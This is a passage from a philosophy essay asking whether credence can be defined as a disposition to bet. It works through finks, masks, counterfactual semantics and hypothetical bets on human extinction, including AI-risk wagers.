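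For rain, we can partly spell out the clause by requiring that a machine offer the ticket at random, that the stake be small, and that the bet have no effect on the weather. The clause then has content, since Ann might turn out to bet at 0.4 under these conditions. But she might suspect that someone has rigged the machine, so we must add that she doesn't treat its offer as evidence about rain, which means that the offer leaves her credence in rain unchanged. We may be able to check this without knowing what her credence is, for instance by seeing that she still leaves her umbrella at home. But then we are relying on signs of her opinion other than bets.

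Extinction has no suitable ordinary conditions. Money would be worthless after extinction, and a worthless prize is a mask, so the clause excludes every ticket on extinction that pays out afterwards in ordinary money. Only extraordinary bets are left, and we would have to require that they not change her credence, even though we have no experience of how people respond to them.

### Counting cases

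According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manley and Wasserman hold that a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus if and only if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. Each case is a scenario specific enough to fix every causally relevant detail, and context helps determine which proportion is suitable. A glass counts as fragile because it would break in enough of the scenarios in which someone strikes it, even if packing or a sorcerer would save it in some others. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a greater proportion of these scenarios.

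Applied to Ann, the analysis gives her a credence of 0.3 in rain if and only if she would bet at 0.3 in a suitable proportion of the cases in which someone offers her a payable bet on it. Suppose for simplicity that there are ten such cases:

| Who makes the offer | Cases | Ann's price for a $1 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| A machine, at random | 4 | 30 cents |
| The neighbour, offering to sell | 3 | 12.5 cents |
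| The neighbour, asking to buy | 3 | 56 cents |

She has no credence in rain if a suitable proportion is more than half, and three credences if three cases in ten are enough. We could take her most common price, which is 30 cents here. But if she moved to a street full of meteorologists, informed offers would presumably count for more, and another price might become the most common even though her opinion of tomorrow's weather hadn't changed.

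The analysis suits fragility better than credence because a glass is more fragile if it would break in a larger proportion of cases. Ann's confidence in rain rises with the price she would pay for the bet, not with the proportion of cases in which she would bet at 0.3. Even for glasses, the proportion is hard to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the sets of cases are infinite and mostly of the same size, and that nobody has a clear rule for how to weight each case.

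In almost every case where someone offers Ann a bet on extinction, the prize is ordinary money and her betting rate is 0. Cases with an outside bookmaker are so unlike the actual world that they should get very little weight. So on this analysis, her credence in extinction is 0.

Vetter defines dispositions without a stimulus. In her view, to be disposed to break is to break in a sufficiently large proportion of the relevant cases, whatever the cause, and a statement about a disposition is more like "it can break" than like a counterfactual. One of her reasons is that fragile things break when twisted or shaken as well as when struck, and there is no special reason to treat any one of these as the test. Credence is similar, since Ann's opinion about the rain affects whether she hangs out the washing as well as how she bets.

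But this version doesn't tell us which cases to count. Ann can bet at 0.3, and with a different forecast she can bet at 0.7. To count only the cases that bear on her present credence, we have to select those in which she has her actual opinion. Dropping the offer doesn't help with extinction either, because she would still have no use for the prize.

### When the bettor's own reasoning is the fink

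When the neighbour offers to sell, Ann lowers her credence by reasoning from what she already thinks about him. So the fink is partly intrinsic to her, and philosophers disagree about whether a thing can have a disposition that its own intrinsic properties would remove or block.

Randolph Clarke thinks a disposition can be finked or masked by something intrinsic to its bearer. Kittle (2015) retells two of his examples in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*. In one, a strong man has an internal condition that would sap his strength as soon as he touched a heavy object. The other is a childhood game of American football in which Clarke broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He holds that he was able to score, and that his own tendency to drop the ball masked this ability. Ashwell (2010) argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept intrinsic ones.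 Turyn thinks the football case is better explained by saying that Clarke had an ability he could exercise successfully only some of the time. Turyn offers drunkenness as a clearer example, since it is a state of the drinker that interferes with what he can otherwise do.

Choi and Toby Handfield disagree. Choi argues that if intrinsic masks were possible, aluminium would be disposed to rust, because it has the sort of structure that makes metals rust and only its own oxide layer protects it. Likewise, healthy birds would be disposed to fall out of the sky because of their weight. In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Handfield accepts ordinary external finks, such as a person ready to douse a flammable object before it can catch fire.

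The closest parallel to Ann is in Handfield and Bird's *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, which discusses what makes it true that a person is following one rule and not another, for example that she means addition by "plus" although she sometimes gets sums wrong. One answer is that she is disposed to add correctly, but other factors, such as losing track in long sums, mask the disposition. Handfield and Bird reply that at least some of the interfering dispositions are her own and fairly permanent, so we can't say that they merely mask a straightforward disposition to follow the rule.

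None of these philosophers was writing about betting rates, but their views have implications for them. For Choi and Handfield, Ann is not disposed to bet at 0.3 when the neighbour offers to sell, because her settled opinion of him would prevent it. Adding a clause about ordinary conditions to the definition doesn't help, because philosophers generally take such conditions to concern a thing's surroundings, not the thing itself. She may still be disposed to bet at 0.3 when a machine makes the offer. Carl also has a credence of 0.3 in rain, but he assumes that anybody or anything offering him a bet knows more than he does. He would lower his price for every seller and raise it for every buyer. He is like the aluminium, and on this view he is not disposed to bet at 0.3 at all.

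Choi's position may even imply that nobody's credence is a disposition to bet. He uses intrinsic finks to distinguish dispositions from categorical properties such as shape. In an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a triangle has an intrinsic property that would make it rectangular if anyone started to count its corners. Until then, it is still a triangle. Choi denies that a glass with similar built-in protection would be fragile. Carl's credence is like the triangle's shape, because he has it until someone tests it with a bet, and his own suspicion then removes it. So by Choi's criterion, his credence isn't a disposition to bet. A defender could reply that Carl doesn't have a credence of 0.3, but it would be odd if his distrust of bookmakers left him without any opinion about the weather.

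Clarke and Ashwell can say that Ann and Carl are both disposed to bet at 0.3, and that their own reasoning would remove the disposition. This gives the right credence but raises the problem we met with Lewis. Ann is then also disposed to bet at 0.125 when the neighbour offers to sell, so we need a reason to identify her credence with one disposition and not the other.

Kittle offers a way to decide between such cases. He argues that a phrase like "disposed to break when dropped" doesn't pick out any one disposition until we add the circumstances. In his example, a metallurgist sorts metal rods by whether they break when she drops them at between 10 and 20 kelvin. A rod that breaks at those temperatures would not break if dropped in her kitchen, but even there it is disposed to break when dropped at 10 kelvin. Kittle adds that a thing can have some dispositions even if it responds only some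 of the time. Perhaps a boy counts as disposed to score if he scores in 30 percent of his runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he drops it in 20 percent. On this proposal, it is absurd to say that a thing has two opposed dispositions only if both require a response nearly every time and the circumstances for one are the same as, or fall within, those for the other.

Ann's dispositions don't conflict by this standard. She is disposed to bet at 0.3 when a random machine makes the offer, and at 0.125 when her neighbour offers to sell. But she now has a separate disposition for each set of circumstances, and the definition needs a rule for choosing which one is her credence. The random machine is the obvious choice for rain, because her bet with it shows what she thought before the offer. But we can make this choice only because we already understand that what she thought then is her credence.

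### How much interference a disposition can survive

Michael Fara's work suggests a reply to Rabinowicz and Eriksson, who doubted that a disposition exists if its own test regularly interferes with it. Fara pointed out that finks, masks and mimics are very common. Turyn agrees that ordinary dispositions very often fail to show themselves. For example, he says he is disposed to make coffee when he wakes in the morning, even though he sometimes sleeps past noon.

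Hájek thinks that most fragile glasses, and perhaps all, are minkish, meaning that they might not break when struck. One reason is chance, and another is that "struck" covers many different blows. If a tenth of a glass's surface is very strong, the blow might land there and the glass survive, so it is false that the glass would break if struck. We can't repair this by saying that it would probably break, because if the blow landed on the strong part, the chance of breaking would be close to 0. "Offers her a bet" is unspecific in the same way, because the offer might come from a stranger or from the neighbour, and Ann would answer them differently.

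Minkish dispositions also refute Lewis's reformed analysis, according to Hájek. If a fragile glass survives a blow by luck, no property of the glass combined with the blow to cause a break. On Lewis's analysis, surprisingly few things would then be fragile. Hájek even allows that a rattlesnake may be disposed to attack when provoked, although it does so less than half the time.

So Ann may be disposed to bet at 0.3 even if she often doesn't. But Rabinowicz and Eriksson object that the interference is systematic as well as frequent. A shop packs a glass whether or not anyone is about to strike it, whereas the neighbour's offer itself changes Ann's price, and nobody can test her rate without making some kind of offer. Their objection still seems too strong for rain, where some offers don't change her credence. It is much more persuasive for extinction, because we call rattlesnakes disposed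 to attack on the grounds that they sometimes do, but Ann never pays anything for a ticket that pays out after extinction.

Allowing for chance still doesn't give Ann an exact credence. If her price could vary by a cent or two, we could use either the average price or the most likely one to define her credence, but nothing in the theory of dispositions determines which.

Some defenders reply that decision theory has always been about theoretical agents, not actual people. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that bets were supposed to make credence observable, and nobody can observe a theoretical agent. They are also unconvinced by a proposal that relies on bets placed from another world. They grant that with enough adjustment we might construct hypothetical betting rates that match a person's credences, but say we would use our independent understanding of those credences to do so.

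Someone who holds only that bets measure credence doesn't need these repairs, because she doesn't claim that credence is a disposition to bet. But she still has to know when a bet is a reliable measure, and the repairs don't help with that. For instance, to check that the offer of a bet hasn't changed the bettor's credence, she needs some other way to find out about that credence.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson add that interference casts doubt on the notion of a betting rate. Ann had no betting rate for rain when her neighbour made the offers, and more than one for going to the party, so we can't find her credence by taking her betting rate and correcting for a known error.

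### What could replace the definition

Rabinowicz and Eriksson would define beliefs by a wider role. In their sketch, beliefs are inner states that come in degrees and help a person flourish by adjusting her behaviour to the state of the world. Flourishing might mean satisfying one's desires, living well by some objective standard, or leaving many offspring. To play this role, beliefs must track the truth as well as guide action. A measure of accuracy such as the Brier score could describe how well they track it.

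This explains why the loyal owner's price isn't his credence. If his best player breaks a leg, his opinion of the team's chances falls, but he would still be ashamed to name a price below 60 cents. His credence is the state that responds to the evidence. The wider role also fits Ann and her neighbour. Her credence of 0.3 comes from the clouds and the forecast, and it influences what she does about the washing before anyone offers her a bet. Her opinions still determine how she bets, but her price may depend on her opinion about a different, more complicated proposition, such as whether it would rain if she bet on it, given that she has been offered the bet.

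Rabinowicz and Eriksson say that their idea needs a lot more work. People sometimes believe things because it makes them feel better, and a belief can help someone without guiding any decision. For example, a learner's confidence can calm her so that she drives well in her test. Beliefs also affect emotions, desires and inferences. Because people are so complicated, Rabinowicz and Eriksson don't expect the correct theory to be simple.

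On this view, Ann can have a credence in extinction even though no bet would reveal it. News of a large asteroid would raise that credence, which might frighten her or discourage her from saving for old age. It is less clear that the role can distinguish a credence of 0.2 from one of 0.25. Her savings also depend on what she thinks money will be worth to her, and her fear also depends on her temperament. Her reaction to new evidence is perhaps a better guide, because it need not depend on a prize. But how much the news should change her credence depends on her other credences, such as how likely she thought the news was if humanity was going to die out.

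Lina Eriksson and Hájek take a more radical view and treat degree of belief as a primitive notion. We use a primitive notion without defining it in simpler terms, as geometers use "point". We learn about it from its place in a wider theory, here the theory of rational belief and decision. The Zen monk, Carl and Ann can then all have credences, whatever they would do if offered a bet.

But if we give up the definition, we lose one of its main attractions, de Finetti's explanation of why credences should obey the laws of probability. If credence is primitive, the sure loss he described shows a fault in a person's betting prices, and we need a further argument that her beliefs are also at fault. We also lose the definition's simple account of what makes Ann's credence in extinction 0.2 rather than 0.25. On a functional view, the two credences should differ in how they respond to evidence or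 influence her, even if the difference is too small for anyone to detect. A primitivist can accept that they differ without saying what the difference consists in.

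## Payment after extinction and bookmakers outside the world

Better theories of dispositions didn't give Ann a price for a bet on extinction, because she still couldn't use the prize. A defender of the betting interpretation can instead change the circumstances of the bet. Somebody might pay Ann after humanity has died out, or spend the prize on an animal she loves. A bookmaker outside the world might pay her, or a duplicate of her in another world might do the betting. Or we might stipulate that payment is possible and that her beliefs stay the same.

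A story like this must meet four conditions. The ticket must still be a bet on human extinction. The story must not be evidence for or against extinction. The prize should be worth as much to the bettor if humanity dies out as if it doesn't, or we should at least be able to correct for the difference. And the bettor must be enough like the actual Ann that we can learn about Ann's credence from the bettor's price.

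Nobody seems to have proposed in print a bet on extinction that pays the bettor after death, benefits animals or involves an outside bookmaker. Sebastian Enqvist did propose the duplicate, but for bets in general. The closest thing to an outside bookmaker is in Scott Alexander's post about overconfidence on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines "Probability Gods" who give you a dollar each time you are right about something you are 99.9999% sure of, and take a million dollars each time you are wrong. He asks people who give human-level AI this century a one-in-a-million chance whether they would accept those terms. The terms are frightening because someone who turned out to be wrong would still be around to pay. They wouldn't frighten someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-million chance, because if it happened, nobody would be left to pay.

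### Heirs, survivors and elephants

People buy contracts that pay out when they die. In a forum thread called *When people ask for your P(doom)* (slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), a commenter imagines having a 20 percent chance of dying in a car accident. A $10 contract that pays $100 after a fatal accident is a bargain for someone who cares about her heirs, but to someone who doesn't, it is as worthless as a ticket on extinction is to Ann. Someone indifferent to her heirs should instead pay almost the full stake for a contract that pays if she survives, which in effect makes her betting partners her heirs. Life insurance works because heirs usually outlive the buyer, but extinction would kill Ann's heirs and betting partners along with her.

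If Ann collects the money herself, she has survived, so humanity has not died out. Her ticket is then a bet that everyone dies except her, which is much less likely than extinction. Careful wording doesn't help much. Caplan's terms count only people on the surface of the Earth, so an astronaut in orbit could win and know it. But the price she would put on the ticket would depend on how likely she thought it was that everyone on the surface would die while she was in orbit, and she would have nowhere to spend the money.

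Visitors might revive Ann's frozen body centuries later, but then humanity would have died out only temporarily. Anyone able to revive the dead might also have been able to save the living, so Ann would have to reconsider how likely extinction was. An afterlife avoids the first problem, because the species could stay extinct while Ann lived on elsewhere. Someone who already believes in an afterlife where people settle their debts could make the bet today. If Ann doesn't believe in one, we have to change her view of the universe before she can bet. She might then expect that a god who preserves souls would also protect the species, or has already set a date for its end.

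An heir doesn't have to be human. Suppose Ann loves elephants, and an automatic pump will give a herd extra weeks of water if her ticket wins. The price of the ticket is also set in weeks of water from that pump, and the pump makes all the adjustments after the bet's outcome is settled. The prize then keeps its value to Ann even if she dies, and the pump's existence gives her no evidence about extinction. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes perhaps the closest real case, a €10,000 bet. It measures the bet's benefits in lives saved and thanks an adviser for comments on grants for farmed animals. But such grants help animals only while there are people to spend the money.

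But the elephants might die out with us. Suppose 0.12 of Ann's credence of 0.20 is for extinctions that spare the elephants, such as one caused by a human virus, and 0.08 is for extinctions that kill them too. Suppose also that the herd is sure to survive if humanity does, and that water is worth the same to her as long as there are elephants to drink it. She breaks even at a rate of 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.80), or 0.13, which is her credence that humanity will die out given that the elephants live. The bet cannot measure the other 0.08 because no elephants would be left to receive the prize, just as a bet with a prize for Ann could not measure any of the 0.20.

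Water may also be worth more or less to the herd without people, since nobody will poach the elephants or look after them. This is a smaller problem than money being worthless to the dead, because a theorist can adjust for the difference by dividing one value by the other, as long as neither is zero. But the method works only for people who care about some creature that could outlive us. To test anyone else, we would first have to change what she cares about.

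### Learning of a bookmaker

If an outside bookmaker pays Ann after extinction, he has to keep her alive to enjoy the prize, so humans are not extinct. Suppose instead that he can see the future and pays the winners a year before the end, disguising the money as an inheritance. (If he paid openly, the winners would know that the end was near and might prevent it.) The bet is then on the extinction of all humans, including Ann, and she has time to spend the prize. If a dollar in her last year is worth three quarters of an ordinary dollar to her, the formula for unequal values of money gives her a betting rate of 0.16 instead of 0.20, and we can correct for the difference.

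This differs from Caplan's bets, where the pessimist gets the same money up front whatever happens later. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2017) that he regarded his bet with Yudkowsky primarily as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent. He would happily have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, not just AI, because he couldn't collect in either case. With a bookmaker who sees the future, Ann would pay more for a ticket that covered every cause if she thought the other causes added to the risk.

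A bookmaker outside the world poses a problem because its existence would be evidence about the risk. People who estimate the risk from AI sometimes consider outsiders. One forecaster, in notes to the market *What's My P(doom) in 2025?*, lists "sold to benevolent aliens" among the possible outcomes and is unsure how benevolent they would be.

Take Dora, whose credence in extinction is 0.20. (All the numbers here are purely illustrative.) She has a credence of 0.01 that there are outsiders who would intervene to protect humanity. She puts extinction at 0.02 if these protectors exist, and at about 0.202 if they don't. Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, models probabilities as proportions of equally likely worlds. If we use 10,000 worlds, Dora's credences look like this:

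| | Worlds | Worlds that end in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Protectors exist | 100 | 2 |
| No protectors | 9,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Now a bookmaker turns up and convinces Dora that he can pay. Suppose this would happen in all 100 worlds with protectors and in 100 of the others, and that those others are no more or less dangerous than the rest of their kind. Dora can rule out every world except these 200. Half of them have protectors, so her credence in protectors has risen from 0.01 to 0.5. About 22 of them end in extinction, 2 with protectors and 20 without. Her new credence is

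0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.202 ≈ 0.11

If she values a prepaid dollar as much as an ordinary one, she will now pay 11 cents for a $1 ticket, although her credence was 0.20 before she met the bookmaker.

The result depends heavily on what she believes about bookmakers. For her credence in extinction to fall to 0.05, the meeting would have to raise her credence in protectors to 0.835. If she shares Ben's suspicion that bookmakers seek out species in danger, she might put extinction at 0.60 in the worlds with a bookmaker but no protectors. Her overall credence in extinction would then rise to 0.31.

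We can't infer the original credence from the price either. Someone who started with a credence of 0.40 in extinction would also pay 11 cents if the bookmaker raised her credence in protectors from 0.01 to 0.76 and her other opinions were like Dora's.

### Supposing that he exists

A defender may object that Dora was supposed to imagine the bookmaker, not to learn that he exists. She could imagine him in two ways, and a standard pair of sentences that Edgington discusses illustrates the difference. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is clearly true, since somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is doubtful, because it concerns how events would have gone from a point before the shooting.

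Dora can likewise ask how likely extinction is if there is in fact a bookmaker. She then looks only at the 200 worlds that have one and gets 0.11, the same credence she would have after learning that he exists. Or she can ask how likely extinction would be if there were a bookmaker. For this she might add to each of the 10,000 worlds a bookmaker who takes bets and changes nothing else. Extinction still happens in 2,000 of those worlds, so the answer is 0.20.

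The second answer is the one we want, but Dora has reached it from outside the story. The definition concerns the price she would name if someone made her the offer. The Dora in the story has met a bookmaker and doesn't know that we added him to her world as a harmless extra, so she reasons like the Dora who learned of him and pays 11 cents. We could instead ask the real Dora what price would be fair in the story. She would say 20 cents, but only by consulting her own opinion about extinction, so we might as well have asked her for that opinion directly.

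Edgington's theory raises a more general problem for the definition. She argues that conditionals don't state facts. Accepting one means being confident of its second part on the supposition of its first, and this confidence is not the probability that any proposition is true. She extends this to counterfactuals, where the relevant probabilities usually belong to a hypothetical state of belief, often one that would have been reasonable at an earlier time. If she is right, there is no fact about what Dora would bet that could define her credence, and we need the idea of a degree of belief to explain what the counterfactual means. Edgington admits that few philosophers accept this view of counterfactuals.

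It also matters which world the ticket is about. In the story, "humanity dies out" would normally refer to the story's humanity, which shares its universe with a bookmaker and perhaps with protectors. Dora's original credence was about humanity in the actual world, so to measure it, a bet made in the imagined world would have to be about actual humanity.

### A duplicate who bets on our world

Rabinowicz and Eriksson report Enqvist's suggestion that a person's credences at a given time are fixed by the bets a duplicate of her would accept at that time. The duplicate lives in another possible world and is exactly like her up to and including that moment, but bets on what happens in the actual world. This stops a bet from affecting its own outcome. If Ann's duplicate bets that Ann will be asleep by midnight, the bet may keep the duplicate awake, but it has no effect on Ann's sleep.

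The duplicate seems even more useful for bets on extinction, because she could still spend money after humanity had died out in our world. But she has all of Ann's evidence, so she will think her own world faces much the same dangers unless we put her somewhere very different from what she expects. Suppose her credence is 0.20 for extinction in each world and 0.18 for extinction in both. That leaves 0.02 for extinction in our world alone. She can use money only if her own world survives, which has a probability of 0.80, so she breaks even at 0.02 / 0.80, or 2.5 cents for a $1 ticket on extinction in our world.

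Guaranteeing that her world will survive would let her count on enjoying the prize, but it would also give her strong evidence that ours will survive, because the two worlds are so alike. Her credence that our humanity will die out, given that hers won't, is again 0.02 / 0.80, so she still pays 2.5 cents. She would bet at 0.20 only if she thought the fates of the two worlds were independent. Someone unsure how dangerous AI is can't easily think that, because AI that is very dangerous in one world is probably very dangerous in the other.

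Rabinowicz and Eriksson object to the suggestion on other grounds. The suggestion prevents the bet from causing anything in our world, but the duplicate can still learn something from having the opportunity to bet. Ann also hasn't heard an offer, so an exact duplicate hasn't heard one either, and once the duplicate hears one, she is no longer a duplicate. And if nothing passes between the worlds, no news of our extinction can reach the duplicate, so somebody who can see into both worlds has to settle the bet, which brings back the outside bookmaker.

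### Keeping every belief the same

The last resort is to say that somebody can pay Dora and that all her beliefs stay the same. Taken literally, this fails, because one of those beliefs is that nobody could pay her, and she would therefore offer nothing for the ticket. So she has to start believing that she can be paid while keeping her credence of 0.20 in extinction.

As we saw with Martin's warning, it is circular to define her credence by holding it fixed. The stipulation can also make Dora incoherent. Suppose she keeps her views about what a bookmaker would show. She then has a credence of 0.5 in protectors, puts extinction at 0.02 if they exist and 0.202 if they don't, and yet prices it at 0.20 instead of 0.11. A customer can exploit this with three tickets that each pay $1 on extinction:

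- He sells her an ordinary ticket for 20 cents.
- He buys from her, for 2 cents, a ticket that counts only if protectors exist.
- He buys from her, for 20.2 cents, a ticket that counts only if they don't.

She refunds the price of the conditional ticket whose condition isn't met. If humanity dies out, she pays the customer on one of the conditional tickets whatever she collects on the ordinary one. She therefore loses 18 cents if protectors exist and gains 0.2 cents if they don't. The customer can then offer her an even-odds bet of 9.1 cents that protectors exist, which she considers fair. If she takes it, she loses 8.9 cents whether or not they exist. Coherent prices were part of the betting definition's appeal, so it would be strange to base the definition on a bettor we have just made incoherent.

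We could fix this by also changing the hypothetical Dora's other beliefs, for instance by having her think that bookmakers have nothing to do with protectors. She would then bet at 0.20. But her opinions about outsiders would differ from the real Dora's, and we would have to know that we had changed only opinions that don't matter.

The stories compare as follows:

| Supposition | Is the ticket still on human extinction? | Is the supposition evidence about extinction? | What is the prize worth? | Is the bettor still like the actual person? |
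|---|---|---|---|---|
| She collects as a survivor or after revival | No, or only on a temporary extinction | Yes, if someone can revive her | Little, if there is nobody to trade with | Mostly |
| She collects in an afterlife | Yes | Possibly | Unclear | Only if she already believes in one |
| The prize goes to elephants | Yes | No | Nothing if the elephants die too | Only if she already cares about them |
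| An outside bookmaker pays afterwards | No, because he has to keep her alive | Yes | Whatever he can offer her | No, she believes in him |
| An outside bookmaker pays beforehand | Yes | Yes | About as much as ordinary money | No, she believes in him |
| A duplicate bets on our world | Yes | Yes, if we guarantee that her world survives | Nothing if her world shares our fate | Only until she hears the offer |
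| Payment is possible and her credence stays the same | Yes | We stipulate that it changes nothing | Its full value | No, unless we also change her other beliefs, she is incoherent |

### Advice from an idealized self

Moral philosophers have faced the conditional fallacy in theories of what people have reason to do. One simple theory is that a person has reason to do whatever she would do if she were fully rational. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, discusses Michael Smith's version of an example by Gary Watson. A woman has just lost so badly at squash that she wants to hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. If she were fully rational, she would walk over and shake hands. But she isn't, and if she walked over, she would lose control and hit her opponent. So she has reason to leave the court and calm down instead.

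Peter Railton and Smith avoid the problem by asking what the idealized self would want for the actual one. Robertson's *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* (2003) quotes Railton's account, on which a person's good is roughly what she would want herself to want if she considered her actual situation with full information and no errors of reasoning. Smith's *Ethics and the A Priori* contrasts an "example model", on which we should do what our idealized selves would do, with his own "advice model", on which we should do what they would want us to do in our actual circumstances. An advisor who knows about the squash player's temper would tell her to leave the court. Southwood has since proposed a similar model for contractualism, which bases morality on what people would agree to in certain hypothetical circumstances.

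We could try this with Ann by imagining a version of her who can collect after extinction, and asking what price this advisor would advise the actual Ann to pay. Like Enqvist's duplicate, the advisor is in one situation and makes a judgement about another. But a good advisor considers Ann's actual circumstances, in which the prize is worthless, so she would tell Ann to buy no tickets and sell as many as she can. We would have to ask the advisor for the price that matches Ann's credence to get 0.20, and the advisor would need to know that credence already.

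Consulting a well-informed advisor might also give us someone else's opinion instead of Ann's. Smith argues that the desires of idealized selves must converge, because otherwise they would be too arbitrary to justify anyone's actions. This makes sense in a theory of what people should do. But we want to know what Ann actually believes about extinction, and if idealized credences converged, they would at best show what everyone should believe about it.

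The objections to the advice model also have counterparts for bets. Robert Johnson, quoted by Tubert, complains that the model connects reasons to advice and not to motivation, since perhaps nobody, rational or not, wants to do what the advisor recommends. Similarly, a price that someone advises Ann to pay is not one that anybody is disposed to pay, and the betting interpretation was about dispositions to bet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), Bedke asks why an idealized self would have desires about what the actual self does. With bets, we could give the advisor a prize for good advice, but then we would have to ask again what the prize is worth to her.

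David Sobel accepts that advice is the better model, but argues that it allows for what he calls fragile reasons, which a person has only until she becomes ideally informed. His example is a food that people are glad to have tasted once and never want again. Someone who has never tried it has a reason to taste it, but her advisor, who has tried it, doesn't. Ann's credence is similarly fragile, because it might change if she were in the advisor's position. Robertson suggests that an ideal advisor may sometimes need only the relevant information, and could share some of the actual person's ignorance. We could therefore imagine an advisor who knows only what Ann knows, plus the fact that someone can pay after extinction. But learning that fact could change Ann's credence.

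In reply to Johnson and Sobel, Tubert says the advisor must hold fixed the person's abilities and the desires that don't rest on her other desires. A man may want to drink from a glass because he wants a gin and tonic and doesn't know the glass contains petrol. The advisor respects his desire for a gin and tonic and disregards his desire to drink from that glass. A similar rule for beliefs would hold fixed only those that don't rest on other beliefs. But Ann's credence in extinction rests on many other beliefs, including that no outsiders are watching over us, so the rule would let her credence change.

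### Fixing what "credence" refers to

The stories about extinction support Rabinowicz and Eriksson's conclusion that we need an independent understanding of credence to construct hypothetical bets that match it. People in the stories whose credence was 0.20 had prices of 2.5, 11 and 13 cents, and we could tell what had distorted each price, such as that the elephants might die or that the bookmaker might be good news. But to recognize these as distortions, we already had to distinguish how likely a person thinks extinction is from everything else that affects her price.

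The best reply is that even a contrived test can fix what a word refers to. Saul Kripke made a similar point about the metre. Someone can introduce the word as the length of a certain bar in Paris without holding that being a metre long consists in matching the bar. The bar would have been longer than a metre if somebody had heated it. We might introduce "credence" as whatever state of a person sets her price when a machine offers her rain tickets at random. The test would then only have to pick out the state, not explain what it is. She could be in the same kind of state about matters on which she can't bet, much as the centre of the sun has a temperature although it would destroy any thermometer.

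This is a good defence of the claim that Ann has some credence in extinction, but it doesn't yet show that the credence is 0.20. Physicists can calculate the temperature at the centre of the sun because known laws connect it to things they can measure from Earth. Ann's credence in extinction is connected to other credences, some of which a machine could test, such as her credence that a new virus will spread next year. But the machine couldn't test her credence about whether anyone would survive.

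On this reply, the outside bookmaker is also unnecessary, because bets on rain are enough to fix what "credence" refers to. If we use bets on extinction instead, we have to choose between stories that give different prices, and we need a better reason for choosing one than that it gives the answer we expected.

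## Whether a hypothetical bet has a single fair price

The betting definition equates Ann's credence in extinction with the rate at which she would bet if someone offered her a payable bet, but it doesn't specify how the bet would be paid. Suppose that she loves elephants, shares Dora's opinions about bookmakers, and has a credence of 0.20. She would bet at 0.13 if the prize went to the herd, and at 0.11 if a bookmaker who could see the future paid her in advance. It isn't clear that she would bet at any single rate if the bet were described only as "payable".

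### Two composers and one nationality

Philosophers illustrate this kind of problem with an example from Quine. Georges Bizet was French and Giuseppe Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Neither answer seems true, because nothing in the antecedent or elsewhere favours one over the other.

Stalnaker and Lewis drew different lessons from such cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* explains. Stalnaker assumed that there is always exactly one closest world in which a possible antecedent is true. Every statement is either true or false in that world, so for any antecedent and consequent, either the consequent would be true or it would not be. Philosophers call this principle conditional excluded middle. Lewis rejected it because he thought several worlds could be equally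 close, and that a counterfactual is true only if its consequent is true in all of them. The composers are both French in some of the closest worlds and both Italian in others, so it is false that Bizet would have been Italian and also false that he would not have been.

Stalnaker replied that closeness is vague. Some ways of making it precise pick out a world with two Frenchmen and others a world with two Italians, so "Bizet would have been Italian" is indeterminate. But "either Bizet would have been Italian or he would not have been" is true however we make closeness precise.

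One argument for Stalnaker's principle concerns a fair coin that nobody ever flips. Most people say it is 50 percent likely that the coin would have landed heads if someone had flipped it, and 50 percent likely that it would have landed tails. These two conditionals can't both be true, so the probability that one of them is true must be 100 percent. This is hard to explain if both are false, as Lewis held. An argument against the principle is that it seems true that Bizet might have been Italian and that he might not have been. Lewis took "might" to be the denial of "would not", so if both of these are true, neither "would" nor "would not" is true. Stalnaker took "might" to express uncertainty about the whole conditional, so either "would" or "would not" could still be true.

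For Ann, suppose that the world with the elephants' pump and the world with the bookmaker are equally close to ours, and that no others are as close. The two views then have these consequences:

| Statement | Stalnaker | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| If the bet were payable, Ann would bet at 0.11 | Indeterminate | False |
| If the bet were payable, Ann would bet at 0.13 | Indeterminate | False |
| If the bet were payable, Ann would bet at 0.20 | False | False |
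| There is one rate at which she would bet if the bet were payable | True | False |

On Lewis's account, the betting definition implies that Ann has no credence in extinction. On Stalnaker's, it implies that she has exactly one credence and that it is definitely not 0.20, but that there is no fact about which value it is. On either account, "She would bet at 0.20" is true only if she bets at 0.20 in every world that could count as closest.

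We could break the tie, because the world with the pump is arguably closer to ours. A pump that waters elephants departs much less from our world than a bookmaker who sees the future. Ann would then have a single betting rate on both accounts, but it would be 0.13.

This way of getting a single answer is also suspect in itself. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, Hájek considers the claim that if he were at least 7 feet tall, he would be exactly 7 feet tall. The claim is true if worlds are closer to ours when his height in them is closer to his actual height. But it is absurd to draw such an exact conclusion from such a vague supposition. It would be just as odd to conclude that if anybody could pay out on extinction, the winnings would go to elephants.

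### Why Hájek thinks the counterfactual is false

Hájek goes further than Lewis. In a story by Stalnaker, Tweedledee and Tweedledum argue about how a fair coin would have landed if someone had tossed it. Stalnaker says neither is right, but Hájek insists in *Most Counterfactuals are False* that both are wrong. He argues that because it is definitely true that the coin might have landed tails, it cannot be true, or even indeterminate, that it would have landed heads.

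Hájek makes a similar argument about unspecific antecedents. He counts "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" as false, even for people who are far more likely to visit Rome. One way for the antecedent to be true and the consequent false is enough to make the conditional false. Wolfgang Schwarz gives another example in *unspecific antecedents*. Bob takes a medicine that reacts badly with alcohol, so it seems true that he would fall ill if he had wine. But he might have had alcohol-free wine, so by Hájek's standard the statement is false.

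By the same standard, "if the bet were payable, Ann would bet at 0.20" is false if any way of paying her would lead her to bet at another rate, even if that way is more far-fetched than the others.

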